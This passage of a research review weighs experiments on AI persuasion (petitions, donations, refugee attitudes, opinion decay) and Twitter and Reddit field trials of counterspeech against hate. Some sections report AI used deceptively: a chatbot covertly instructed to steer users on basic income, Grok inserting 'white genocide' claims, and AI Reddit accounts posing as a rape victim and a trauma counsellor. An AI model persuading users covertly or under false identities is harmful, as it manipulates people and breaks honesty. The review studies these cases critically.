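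Signing rose a lot in both experiments, so this result does not mean that the AI changed opinions but left behaviour alone. The correlation describes only whether the conditions with larger effects on support also had larger effects on signing. If four chatbots raised support by 6, 7, 8 and 9 points and signing by 20, 19, 19 and 20, all four would change both outcomes, but the correlation would be exactly zero. When every version gets roughly the same number of signatures, there is hardly any variation in signing for attitudes to predict.

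Both correlations are also very imprecise because there are so few conditions. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The problem is worse because random error in measuring each effect tends to pull a correlation towards zero, and the first experiment had only about 430 people per condition.

Each data point in these correlations also represents a condition rather than a person. Within each condition, the participants who came to like the petition more may well have been the ones who signed it.

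The data do count against the common shortcut of testing several versions of a message on an opinion scale and using the winner to change behaviour. In the second experiment, someone who picked a strategy for its effect on support could have chosen issue information and got a signing rate several points lower than another strategy would have produced. A campaign that tests draft counterspeech by asking readers whether it changed their minds runs the same risk.

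### Mobilizing supporters and converting opponents

To sign a petition, a person has to favour it and take the trouble to act. Suppose 60 people out of 100 favour a petition, but only 20 of them would sign it. One chatbot mobilizes supporters by persuading another 15 of the 60 to sign, which raises signing by 15 percentage points and leaves support unchanged. A second chatbot converts 15 of the 40 opponents, but their new support is too weak for any of them to sign, so support rises by 15 points and signing stays the same. If some versions of an AI are better at mobilizing and others at converting, effects on attitudes and behaviour can easily be unrelated.

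The petition experiments gave the AI plenty of opportunity to mobilize people who already agreed with a petition. One petition was about trees and another was about continuing care for disabled children, and few people oppose either. Participants who had already given a petition the highest rating could not rate it any higher, but they could still sign it.

Getting a man to stop posting abuse about immigrants means getting him to give up something that fits his views. That is closer to conversion than the task in the petition experiments, where the AI could often work with what people wanted. A warning about his job might stop him without changing his views, but it still has to work against what he wants to do.

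Bystanders are a better match because many of them disapprove of the abuse they see online but stay silent. Getting them to support the target or report the post would be mobilization. The petition results give some reason to expect that AI could help do this, at least with people who will talk to it for several turns.

### Giving money

In the fourth study in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a more costly action. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, which was one of the strategies from the petition research.

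Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The AI's effect was therefore about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The difference of 14.7 points is better established (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

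Most of the difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 pp higher with the AI than with the canvassers, while the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pp higher. The AI seems to have raised donations more by encouraging people who were already willing to give than by persuading reluctant people.

Participants also rated their partner on seven persuasion strategies, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. Its largest lead was on helping people plan how to act, although its instructions specified a different strategy. People who have just been persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything, so these ratings are weak evidence of why a conversation worked.

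Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may not generalize to real decisions about giving. Participants were also giving away part of a small windfall from the study, which is easier than setting up a monthly payment. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe the donation as low-stakes. But the AI and the canvassers asked for the same small sum, so its size does not explain why the AI raised more.

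The AI's lead was much smaller for short written appeals. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six posts for cancer charities, each of at most 280 characters. GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people had written the other half. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

| Human writers | Share of the bonus given to each AI-written post | Share given to each human-written post |
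|---|---|---|
| Students and graduates trained in behavioural science | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Members of the public competing for a $10 prize | 13.3% | 10.5% |

The AI's advantage was statistically significant in both experiments but amounted to less than a third of a cent per post. Everyone saw appeals for all six charities, so the experiments don't show how much the posts increased giving overall.

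These posts are unusually relevant to counterspeech because the AI-written ones averaged about 36 words, roughly the length of a social media reply. The results suggest an AI can write a message of that length slightly better than an ordinary person. The AI's lead of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points is far below the 14.7 points in the conversations, but the two designs differ too much to attribute the gap to conversation alone.

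Caffier and colleagues also asked participants to rate how persuasive each post was. As a group, the AI's posts got higher ratings and raised more money, but for single posts, ratings were only modestly correlated with donations (0.34 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second). The correlations for likes were slightly weaker, at 0.26 and 0.31. All of these correlations may be too high, because the same people rated the posts and donated in one sitting and could have wanted to be consistent.

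### Outcomes closer to hateful posting

Two other projects measured outcomes closer to what counterspeech aims to change. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Participants also wrote a mock social media post. Arguments against the theory greatly improved these posts, while arguments for it had little effect on them.

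So a change in belief carried over into what people wrote in one direction but hardly at all in the other. This is encouraging, because the direction that carried over is the one that matters for correcting false claims about immigrants. But nobody published the posts, and the participants had started out uncertain.

In the second project, *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of AI conversation with a neutral chat. The AI corrected misconceptions, interviewed people about their views, encouraged them to imagine refugees' lives, or led them through a role-play as a refugee. In a British experiment with 554 people, the role-play raised support for refugees, which included willingness to help, by 9.7 percentage points. Correcting misconceptions raised it by only 1.1 points, which could easily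 be chance.

Facts did better in a smaller Kenyan experiment than in the British one: factual correction raised support by 6.9 percentage points and role-play by 12.6. Still, the British result suggests that the fact-heavy style that works for policy opinions may not be best for changing attitudes to a group of people.

General perceptions of refugees, such as whether they are a threat, did not change significantly in either country. In Britain, role-play improved them by an estimated 3.9 pp, but the margin of error includes both no change and an improvement of 8 pp. People may have become more willing to help refugees without thinking better of them, or the experiment may have missed a modest improvement. All the outcomes were also answers to questions, and people asked to play a refugee could fairly easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

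### What remains after weeks and months

Some of the shortest follow-ups found no fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) studied intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong, in 400 people. The effect of a conversation with AI was the same after 14 days as immediately afterwards.

Two studies of moral judgment also found effects after two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had only about 50 participants, too few to tell whether the effect had grown or shrunk. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), the effect of a chatbot that judged actions by moral rules had partly faded, while the effect of one that judged actions by their consequences showed no clear decline.

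However, when Bashardoust and colleagues ran a third experiment with a follow-up after two weeks, the effects were weaker than in the first two experiments and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.070).

In studies with longer follow-ups, most of the effect on political opinions faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

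*AI out-persuades expert humans* has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from all four studies. Of the 4,055 people in the three policy studies, 2,782 rated the same statements again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero.

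| Outcome | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| British policy opinions (*The Levers of Political Persuasion*) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Preference between candidates | More than 1 month | About a third |
| British policy opinions (*AI out-persuades expert humans*) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Donation to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

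The two sets of results on British policy suggest that the effect on opinions fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, about a hundredth of 1% would be left after ten months, far below the 14% that remained in the later study. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

People might rate a statement higher just after a conversation to be agreeable, then drop the extra points later, so some of the early loss may not be forgetting. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness or inattention can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good argument about the 1.9 pp that remained, but it hardly applies to the 11 pp that disappeared.

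In the follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as the humans did. This does not support the worry that AI persuades by sending long messages too fast for people to think of objections. If AI worked this way, its effects should fade faster than those of slower human persuaders, because psychologists find that less considered changes of mind are less stable.

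Changes in belief about conspiracy theories seem to last longer than changes in political opinion. In the original experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the reduction in belief was still present after two months. The difference may arise because someone who has seen the evidence against a conspiracy theory has less reason to return to it, whereas people keep reconsidering policy questions that come up in everyday news and conversation. No experiment has compared the two kinds of change over the same period.

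Correcting one false belief doesn't seem to keep people from believing another. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who judged true and false information over four weeks. They became less accurate at judging new items without the AI's help, possibly because they had come to depend on it or were tired. A poster who accepts that one crime statistic is false might share another false one the following week.

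The donation effect showed the least evidence of lasting. About 4.5 months after the conversation, participants received a new £1 bonus and chose again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The original control group had only 341 people, so the study could have missed an effect of a few percentage points, but probably not one as large as the original 21.3 points.

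### A single act and a habit

This fading may not matter much when a fundraiser or petition organizer needs someone to act only once. If someone signs a petition ten minutes after a conversation, the signature still counts even if they lose interest by the weekend, so the AI's persuasive effect has to last only until they sign.

Like signing a petition or donating, deleting a hateful post is something a person has to do only once, so a reply that makes the poster uneasy for five minutes could be enough. But to stop posting hate, he has to hold back each time something makes him angry, long after he last saw the reply. Persuasion research is much less informative about this kind of change, because nobody in the petition or donation experiments had to give up a habit.

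They also did things that most people approve of and that required almost nothing of them, in studies that paid them to take part. A poster who deletes his attack on immigrants may feel that he is backing down, and his followers may agree. Planning strategies might help someone who already wants to stop, for instance by getting him to decide to wait a day before answering any post about housing. They would not help someone who sees nothing wrong with what he writes.

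Repeated conversations might keep an effect alive, but Velez and colleagues found that persuasive conversations rarely come up on their own.

If a counterspeech reply at first reduced hateful posts by 20%, people who had each written ten a month would write eight. If this effect faded as the changes in opinion on British policy did, their monthly total would be back to about 9.2 after one month and 9.7 after ten, reductions of 8% and 3%. A trial that counted posts only in the first few days would appear successful, but one that counted them ten months later would need a very large number of posters to detect any effect.

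## Reaching people who did not ask to be persuaded

In the policy, petition and donation experiments, people agreed to have a conversation before anyone tried to persuade them. Elsewhere, a persuader has to get people's attention first. The political scientist John Zaller built an influential account of public opinion around this problem in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that a message changes someone's mind only if they take it in and then accept it.

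The chance that an argument persuades someone is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. People who are more likely to receive an argument are often less likely to accept it. For example, people who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know more counterarguments. Suppose that people who ignore politics receive 20% of arguments and accept half of those, people with a moderate interest receive 60% and accept 30%, and enthusiasts receive 95% and accept 5%. A typical argument would then persuade 10% of the first group, 18% of the second and about 5% of the enthusiasts.

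### The cost of starting a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated how likely people are to talk to a political chatbot and how likely they are to be persuaded by it. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, conversations with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet moved opinion about as much as videos of people making the same case. In one experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for lower college fees for immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In a later comparison of seven models, Chen and colleagues found that newer chatbots outperform campaign ads, but even these can persuade only the people who talk to them.

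To measure how many people would choose to chat with an AI, the team bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to do so. One version offered them $1. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If each of those conversations had the lasting 5-point effect, the average effect on everyone who saw the ad would be about 0.04 points.

The team then compared the cost of several ways of reaching voters.

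| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper than the video because the researchers assumed that the video would keep only 1% of the effect it had in a survey, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube ad that viewers couldn't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. At 14%, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

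Some difference in treatment is fair, because a person who types two messages is paying attention, while a YouTube viewer may be looking away. Still, Chen and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that people recruited on Prolific were more open to the chatbot than those recruited through Meta ads. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that taking part in a scientific study may have made the AI seem more neutral than it would elsewhere.

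### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The owner of a popular chatbot could try to persuade users without recruiting anyone, by changing the chatbot's instructions so that it took a side whenever a particular subject came up. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues tested what a subtler attempt could achieve.

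The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled (4,423 people). For four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot instructed to argue covertly against their existing view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

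Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot covert instructions to bring up basic income only where it fit naturally in a conversation that already touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. The chatbot was to explain what basic income is and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because ordinary questions about money easily lead to it.

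The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. So they added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered basic income at least once, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. Overall, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

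In the final survey, which 2,566 people answered, the covert group had moved 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069). The open conversation moved people 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

### The effect on those reached

If the covert chatbot failed only because it rarely got a chance to argue, the people it did argue with should have moved about as much as those in the open conversation. The earlier estimate of 0.06 SD counted everyone who encountered the subject as reached, while Velez and colleagues counted only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share reached in this narrower sense by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 SD for the people reached.

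The division is valid under two assumptions:

- **Exclusion restriction.** Assignment affects opinions only through these persuasive conversations. The assumption would fail if the instructions also coloured the chatbot's answers about welfare in conversations that never mentioned basic income. Part of the 0.034 would then have come from elsewhere, and 0.068 would be too high.
- **Monotonicity.** Nobody missed a persuasive conversation because the researchers had assigned them to the covert chatbot. This is safe here, since fewer than 1% of people with the ordinary chatbot had such a conversation at all.

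The result also covers only people whose use of the chatbot gave it a chance to make the argument, and it combines those who heard the argument once with those who heard it five times.

Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and a factor of about five remains. The estimated effect on the people reached is imprecise, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.136 SD, is less than half the effect of the open conversation.

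### Why the mentions had so little effect

One likely reason is that the mentions were short. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. AI seems to persuade largely through the amount of information it supplies, and a couple of sentences can't supply much. If the effect were proportional to the number of words, 54 words would produce about 0.09 SD, which is close to 0.068. This estimate is rough, because the first few facts may persuade more than later ones.

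Delay might also explain the difference. People answered the questions right after the open conversation, but days or weeks after most of the covert mentions. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people who, shortly before the final survey, had a conversation that offered an opening for a covert mention.

| Group | Effect of assignment (SD) | Estimated effect on those reached (SD) |
|---|---|---|
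| Everyone who answered | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Opening in the last 7 days | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Opening in the last 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Even a mention within the past day seems to have had only two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison isn't randomized, though, because people chose when to talk about money, and those who did so just before the survey may be easier to persuade on the subject. The effect also had little time to fade, since almost half of the people who ever encountered basic income first did so in the last three weeks.

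A pilot on the same platform shows how quickly such an effect can fade. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which argued to some that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

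Velez and colleagues also use the pilot to show that their kind of covert instruction can persuade once people are talking about the subject. The pilot tests this only partially, because its instructions were much less restrained. They told the chatbot to make the whole case for social media and not to volunteer any harms, whereas the basic income chatbot was limited to a sentence or two.

That restraint probably reduced the effect as well. The chatbot had more trouble working in arguments against basic income than arguments for it, and when it did argue against the policy, it often conceded the benefits first. Its covert arguments moved supporters by 0.022 SD and opponents by 0.057 SD, a difference small enough to be chance. Supporters were not simply harder to persuade, since the open conversation moved them by 0.42 SD and opponents by only 0.22 SD.

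We cannot tell how much each explanation contributes, because the researchers did not vary length, delay and restraint separately, and the restraint is one reason the mentions were short.

More mentions might have helped, but the evidence on that is weak. Velez and colleagues used participants' conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would offer. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. They suggest that the message did little even when people received it. However, if every mention had added the same small amount, the effect would have differed between these thirds by only about 0.03 SD, and by a rough calculation the experiment was too small to detect that.

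### What users noticed

A company could get around the restraint by telling its chatbot to argue harder, but users might object. Even the covert version made people slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less inclined to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 SD each, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

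These are changes in what people said they would do. Their trust in the chatbot and the number of messages they sent did not fall detectably. This is only weak evidence that a company could do the same without losing users, because the study paid participants for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, whereas users of a commercial chatbot can leave whenever they like.

The attempt to persuade was much more obvious in the open conversation. People rated that chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than others rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. The open conversation had ten times the effect on opinion, but it also aroused about ten times as much suspicion.

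### The dispute over influence in the real world

Commentators disagree about what to conclude from the gap between surveys and ordinary use. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, whether the purpose is good or bad. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". He looked for signs of AI influence in the 2026 US midterm elections and in foreign propaganda and found almost none.

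His clearest evidence is about reception. One campaign used a chatbot to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people contacted. The chatbot may well have persuaded some of these few, since they spent at least four times as long with it as participants typically spent in the British policy experiments.

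The election results are weaker evidence. Tadepalli points out that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Watching an AI-generated ad is different from talking with an AI, and polls can miss by several points for reasons unrelated to advertising. An error of that size would hide a one-point gain for the Republicans. He also cites OpenAI's first report, from 2024, on covert propaganda operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, but the models were much less capable then.

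The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which reviews two years of the institute's research, mentions reports of AI being used for extremist recruitment and to create false identities for getting jobs at Western companies. It cautions that these cases do not show how effective the influence was.

The best reply to the sceptics is that small effects are hard to detect. Velez and colleagues needed a randomized experiment with thousands of people to detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, and they note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. If 1% of voters switched sides, the winning margin would change by two percentage points. But their estimate of a 1 percentage point effect on a yes-or-no question is too imprecise to rely on, because its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

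Linch describes a case where AI persuaded people outside a paid study. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. They also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The result shows that AI can persuade people who are not paid to listen. But everyone who posted there had asked for opposing arguments, so the accounts never had to win the attention of people who hadn't.

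Some of the disagreement is about the future. Linch thinks AI's real-world influence is currently weaker than the experiments suggest, but argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders. Velez and colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to become more common as people use chatbots for more of their lives. These opportunities are starting from a low level, with about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerning elections or voting in one week of September 2026.

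Reaching more people would also have a limited effect by itself. If the covert chatbot had reached everyone, and the rest had responded like the people it did reach, its average effect would have doubled to 0.068 SD. A much larger effect would require longer or more forceful arguments, which users are more likely to notice.

### Uninvited, in public and as a rebuke

A shortage of openings held back the covert chatbot, but this problem hardly applies to counterspeech. Only 0.3% of conversations on the platform were about immigration. The covert group averaged 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, so a chatbot that waited for the subject to come up would have had about one opening for every five people. A counterspeaker already has an opening in the hateful post, and the reply can be entirely about that post, while the chatbot had to fit its argument into an answer about something else.

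A reply to a post usually triggers a notification, and people tend to be curious about what others say to them. Posters should therefore be more likely to read a reply than an ad or a campaign text. It is still far from certain that they will read all of it, since they may stop once they see that it is hostile.

Counterspeech messages are also short, with a typical reply even shorter than the 54 words of a covert mention. A campaign that invited people who post abuse to have a longer conversation with a chatbot would struggle to get them to take part, as the Meta ads did. Delay also matters for counterspeech when the aim is lasting change.

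Nobody expects the purpose of counterspeech to be hidden, so it doesn't need the chatbot's restraint. But people are suspicious of it from the start, which is what the chatbot's restraint was meant to avoid. Participants had used the chatbot for a month and found it helpful before it began to argue with them, and noticing its bias still made them less willing to keep it. A stranger who rebukes someone in public starts without that goodwill.

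Acceptance is therefore likely to be the hardest step for counterspeech. Someone who often posts about immigrants probably resembles Zaller's enthusiasts, and the public setting may make it even harder for them to accept the point.

Bystanders have less reason to resist the rebuke because it isn't aimed at them, but they get no notification and will see the reply only if the platform shows it to them as they scroll. The audience for an online ad is in much the same position, and the experts Chen and colleagues consulted expected an ad shown this way to lose most of the effect it has in a survey.

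## Field trials of counterspeech written by people

Before anyone used language models for counterspeech, researchers tested human-written messages on people who had posted abuse and had not agreed to hear objections. Four randomized trials, all on Twitter between 2015 and early 2022, provide the best baseline. In each, the researchers used accounts they controlled to send people a single message, and sent nothing to a control group. The results therefore cover everyone who was sent a message, including people who never read it and people who read it and didn't care.

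### The sender's race and following

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether the effect of objecting to racist abuse depends on who objects. He found 242 white men who had aimed an anti-black slur at another user in August or September 2015 and who regularly used offensive language. All the men outside the control group got the same reply, which began "Hey man, just remember that there are real people who are hurt". The accounts that sent it differed in whether they had the name and cartoon portrait of a white or a black man, and in whether they had at most 10 followers or just over 500, most of them bought.

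Munger expected people to take norms mainly from their own group, and especially from its prominent members. Only the white account with many followers had a statistically significant effect. Over the first week, the men it rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. The average reduction was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month. These averages all start from the day of the reply, which implies a reduction of only about 0.06 a day after the first week. After two months there was no detectable effect.

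Chung and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that counterspeech works better from influential members of the poster's own group. But only 50 men heard from the successful sender, and the other three senders also had small, non-significant effects in the same direction. The trial is therefore better evidence that this one sender had an effect than that it was more effective than the others.

One type of rebuke may also have backfired. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, a rebuke from the black account with few followers increased use of the slur by 0.28 a day over the first week. Munger had expected these men to respond better than anonymous ones. Each of the five experimental groups included fewer than 20 of these men, so the result suggests a risk but does not establish one.

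### Borrowed religious authority

In *#No2Sectarianism*, Siegel and Badaan (2020) studied 957 Twitter users who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. About two-thirds of the users were in the Gulf states. In February 2018, an account under the name Mohammed Ahmed sent them one of five messages. One was a plain objection, and the other four appealed to a shared Arab or religious identity, with or without an endorsement from an authority.

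Only the religious appeal with an endorsement clearly worked. Compared with the control group, people who received it posted 0.9 fewer anti-Shia tweets on the first day, 1.6 fewer over the rest of the first week, 2.8 fewer in the second week and 6.4 fewer from day 15 to day 30. After the first day, the reduction held steady at 0.3 to 0.4 tweets a day.

This is a surprisingly large effect for one message. The average user had posted 10.6 anti-Shia tweets in the month before, and the estimated reductions add up to almost 12. The average is unstable because a few people posted far more than the rest (the median was 3). A statistical model that adjusts for earlier posting implies reductions of 52% to 75%, depending on the period. Even these are far larger than the reductions in the other trials, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

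The plain objection had almost no effect on average, but its effect depended on how many of a person's contacts posted anti-Shia content. On the first day, it reduced anti-Shia tweets by 0.9 among people with relatively few such contacts and increased them by 0.6 among people with many. The appendix reports many subgroup comparisons, so some differences could be due to chance, but this one makes sense because someone whose friends all use the slur has good reason to think that the stranger is the one breaking the norm.

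Mohammed Ahmed was not a religious leader. The message's authority came from the endorsement it contained, which suggests that a counterspeaker who lacks authority can sometimes gain it by citing someone who has it. An AI account could do the same by accurately quoting a leader the poster respects.

### Empathy, humour and warnings

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) kept the sender the same and varied the message in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment*. Between November 2020 and January 2021, accounts with about 100 followers and no visible race or gender replied to xenophobic or racist tweets. The analysis covers 1,350 users over four weeks.

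In the empathy message, the account told posters that their words hurt people and, in one version, that such language "really hurts" African Americans. In the warning, it reminded them that friends and family could see the tweet. The humorous reply was a picture of an animal with a caption such as "It's time to stop tweeting".

Empathy-based counterspeech raised the share of people who deleted the original tweet by 8.4 percentage points. People who received it also posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the four weeks, a reduction of about a third according to Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*. Humour and warnings had no consistent effects, but each group had fewer than 300 people, so the trial could have missed modest effects.

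The result for empathy is fragile. Hangartner and colleagues tested six outcomes for each message, which made it more likely that at least one would show an effect by chance. After they corrected for this, none of the individual effects was significant at the usual 5% level, though the effect on deletion came very close (p = 0.053). A joint test across four outcomes still indicated that empathy had some effect.

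People in the empathy group posted 91.6 fewer tweets in total but only 1.3 fewer xenophobic ones, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not fall significantly. The reply may have led them to use Twitter less for a while without making them any less hostile when they used it.

### Taking the other person's perspective

Many of the same researchers then ran a larger trial. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, speech, followed the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets, mostly Americans, for four weeks in the winter of 2021–22. They compared three ways of getting someone to consider another person's perspective:

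- **Imagining it.** The message asked the poster to consider how hurtful the tweet would be to a member of the group.
- **Drawing an analogy.** It asked the poster to "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter".
- **Hearing about it.** It mentioned a friend or colleague from the group who had received such tweets and been hurt.

A fourth message conveyed only disapproval, saying that Twitter is nicer when people express their opinions respectfully. It is similar to the appeal to norms described earlier.

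In the control group, 5.1% of people deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7% for the three perspective messages combined and 6.6% for disapproval, which was not significantly different from the control group. The perspective messages therefore produced about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The analogy did slightly better than the other two perspective messages, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The analogy would also suit an AI account, which could not truthfully claim to have a friend who was hurt.

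The effect on later behaviour is less certain. Xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of all tweets in the control group and 0.3% in the group sent a perspective message, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a large reduction or none, partly because most of these people rarely posted anything xenophobic. Derksen, one of the researchers, had listed the observed reduction among the findings in a conference abstract with the same title.

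The trial also measured how bystanders reacted. Tweets that received a perspective message averaged 0.91 likes, compared with 1.98 in the control group. Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, but if they were otherwise typical, 3.6% more deletions would lower the average only to about 1.9, so most of the fall must have another cause. Perhaps bystanders hesitated to endorse a tweet once someone had objected to it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.08).

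The posters' replies made the results look much worse. Of the 418 replies, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the abuse or attacked the account. But most posters never replied, and a counterspeaker who judged success by replies alone would miss those who deleted their tweets without answering.

| Trial | People | What worked best | Effect compared with no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | 242 white men | White sender with many followers | 0.11 fewer slurs a day over a month, none detectable after two |
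| Siegel and Badaan | 957 users, mostly in the Gulf | Religious appeal with an endorsement | 6.4 fewer anti-Shia tweets in days 15–30 |
| Hangartner and colleagues | 1,350 English-speaking users | Empathy | 8.4 pp more deletions, 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets in four weeks |
| Gennaro and colleagues | 2,102 users, mostly American | Perspective messages | 3.6 pp more deletions, no clear change in later posting |

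### Newcomers to hate communities

All of these trials used messages researchers designed, but counterspeech from ordinary users is often ruder. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened when people posted hate for the first time in one of 104 hate communities on Reddit. An automated tool scored counterspeech in these communities as 88% more toxic than replies that contained neither hate speech nor counterspeech.

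The replies were not randomly assigned, so the researchers built comparison groups from past data. They matched each newcomer who had received counterspeech with one who had received another kind of reply and one who had received none, which gave 16,513 sets of three. The matching used 13 features, including what the comment said, how busy the discussion was and how active the person had been on Reddit. The outcome was whether the newcomer later posted in another discussion in the same community.

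Newcomers who received counterspeech were 2.0 percentage points less likely to continue, while those who received a hateful reply were 3.1 points more likely to. Newcomers to a hate community can take a hateful reply as a welcome. Toxic counterspeech was more likely than polite counterspeech to draw a toxic answer in the same discussion.

The replies may not have caused the 2-point difference, because matching deals only with confounding from features the researchers measured. For example, a post might attract outside attention, which brings in both critics and visitors who write one nasty comment and never return. These visitors would receive more counterspeech than committed members and would also be more likely to leave, even if no one read the replies. A modest bias of this kind could produce a 2-point difference.

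*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, reached a different conclusion. It reports that in 25 communities, polite counterspeech had little effect, while hostile counterspeech made newcomers about 10% more likely to leave. In the later version, non-toxic counterspeech was associated with leaving. Toxic counterspeech was associated with staying, but that estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion. Even if non-toxic counterspeech does cause people to leave, they may take their hostility to another site.

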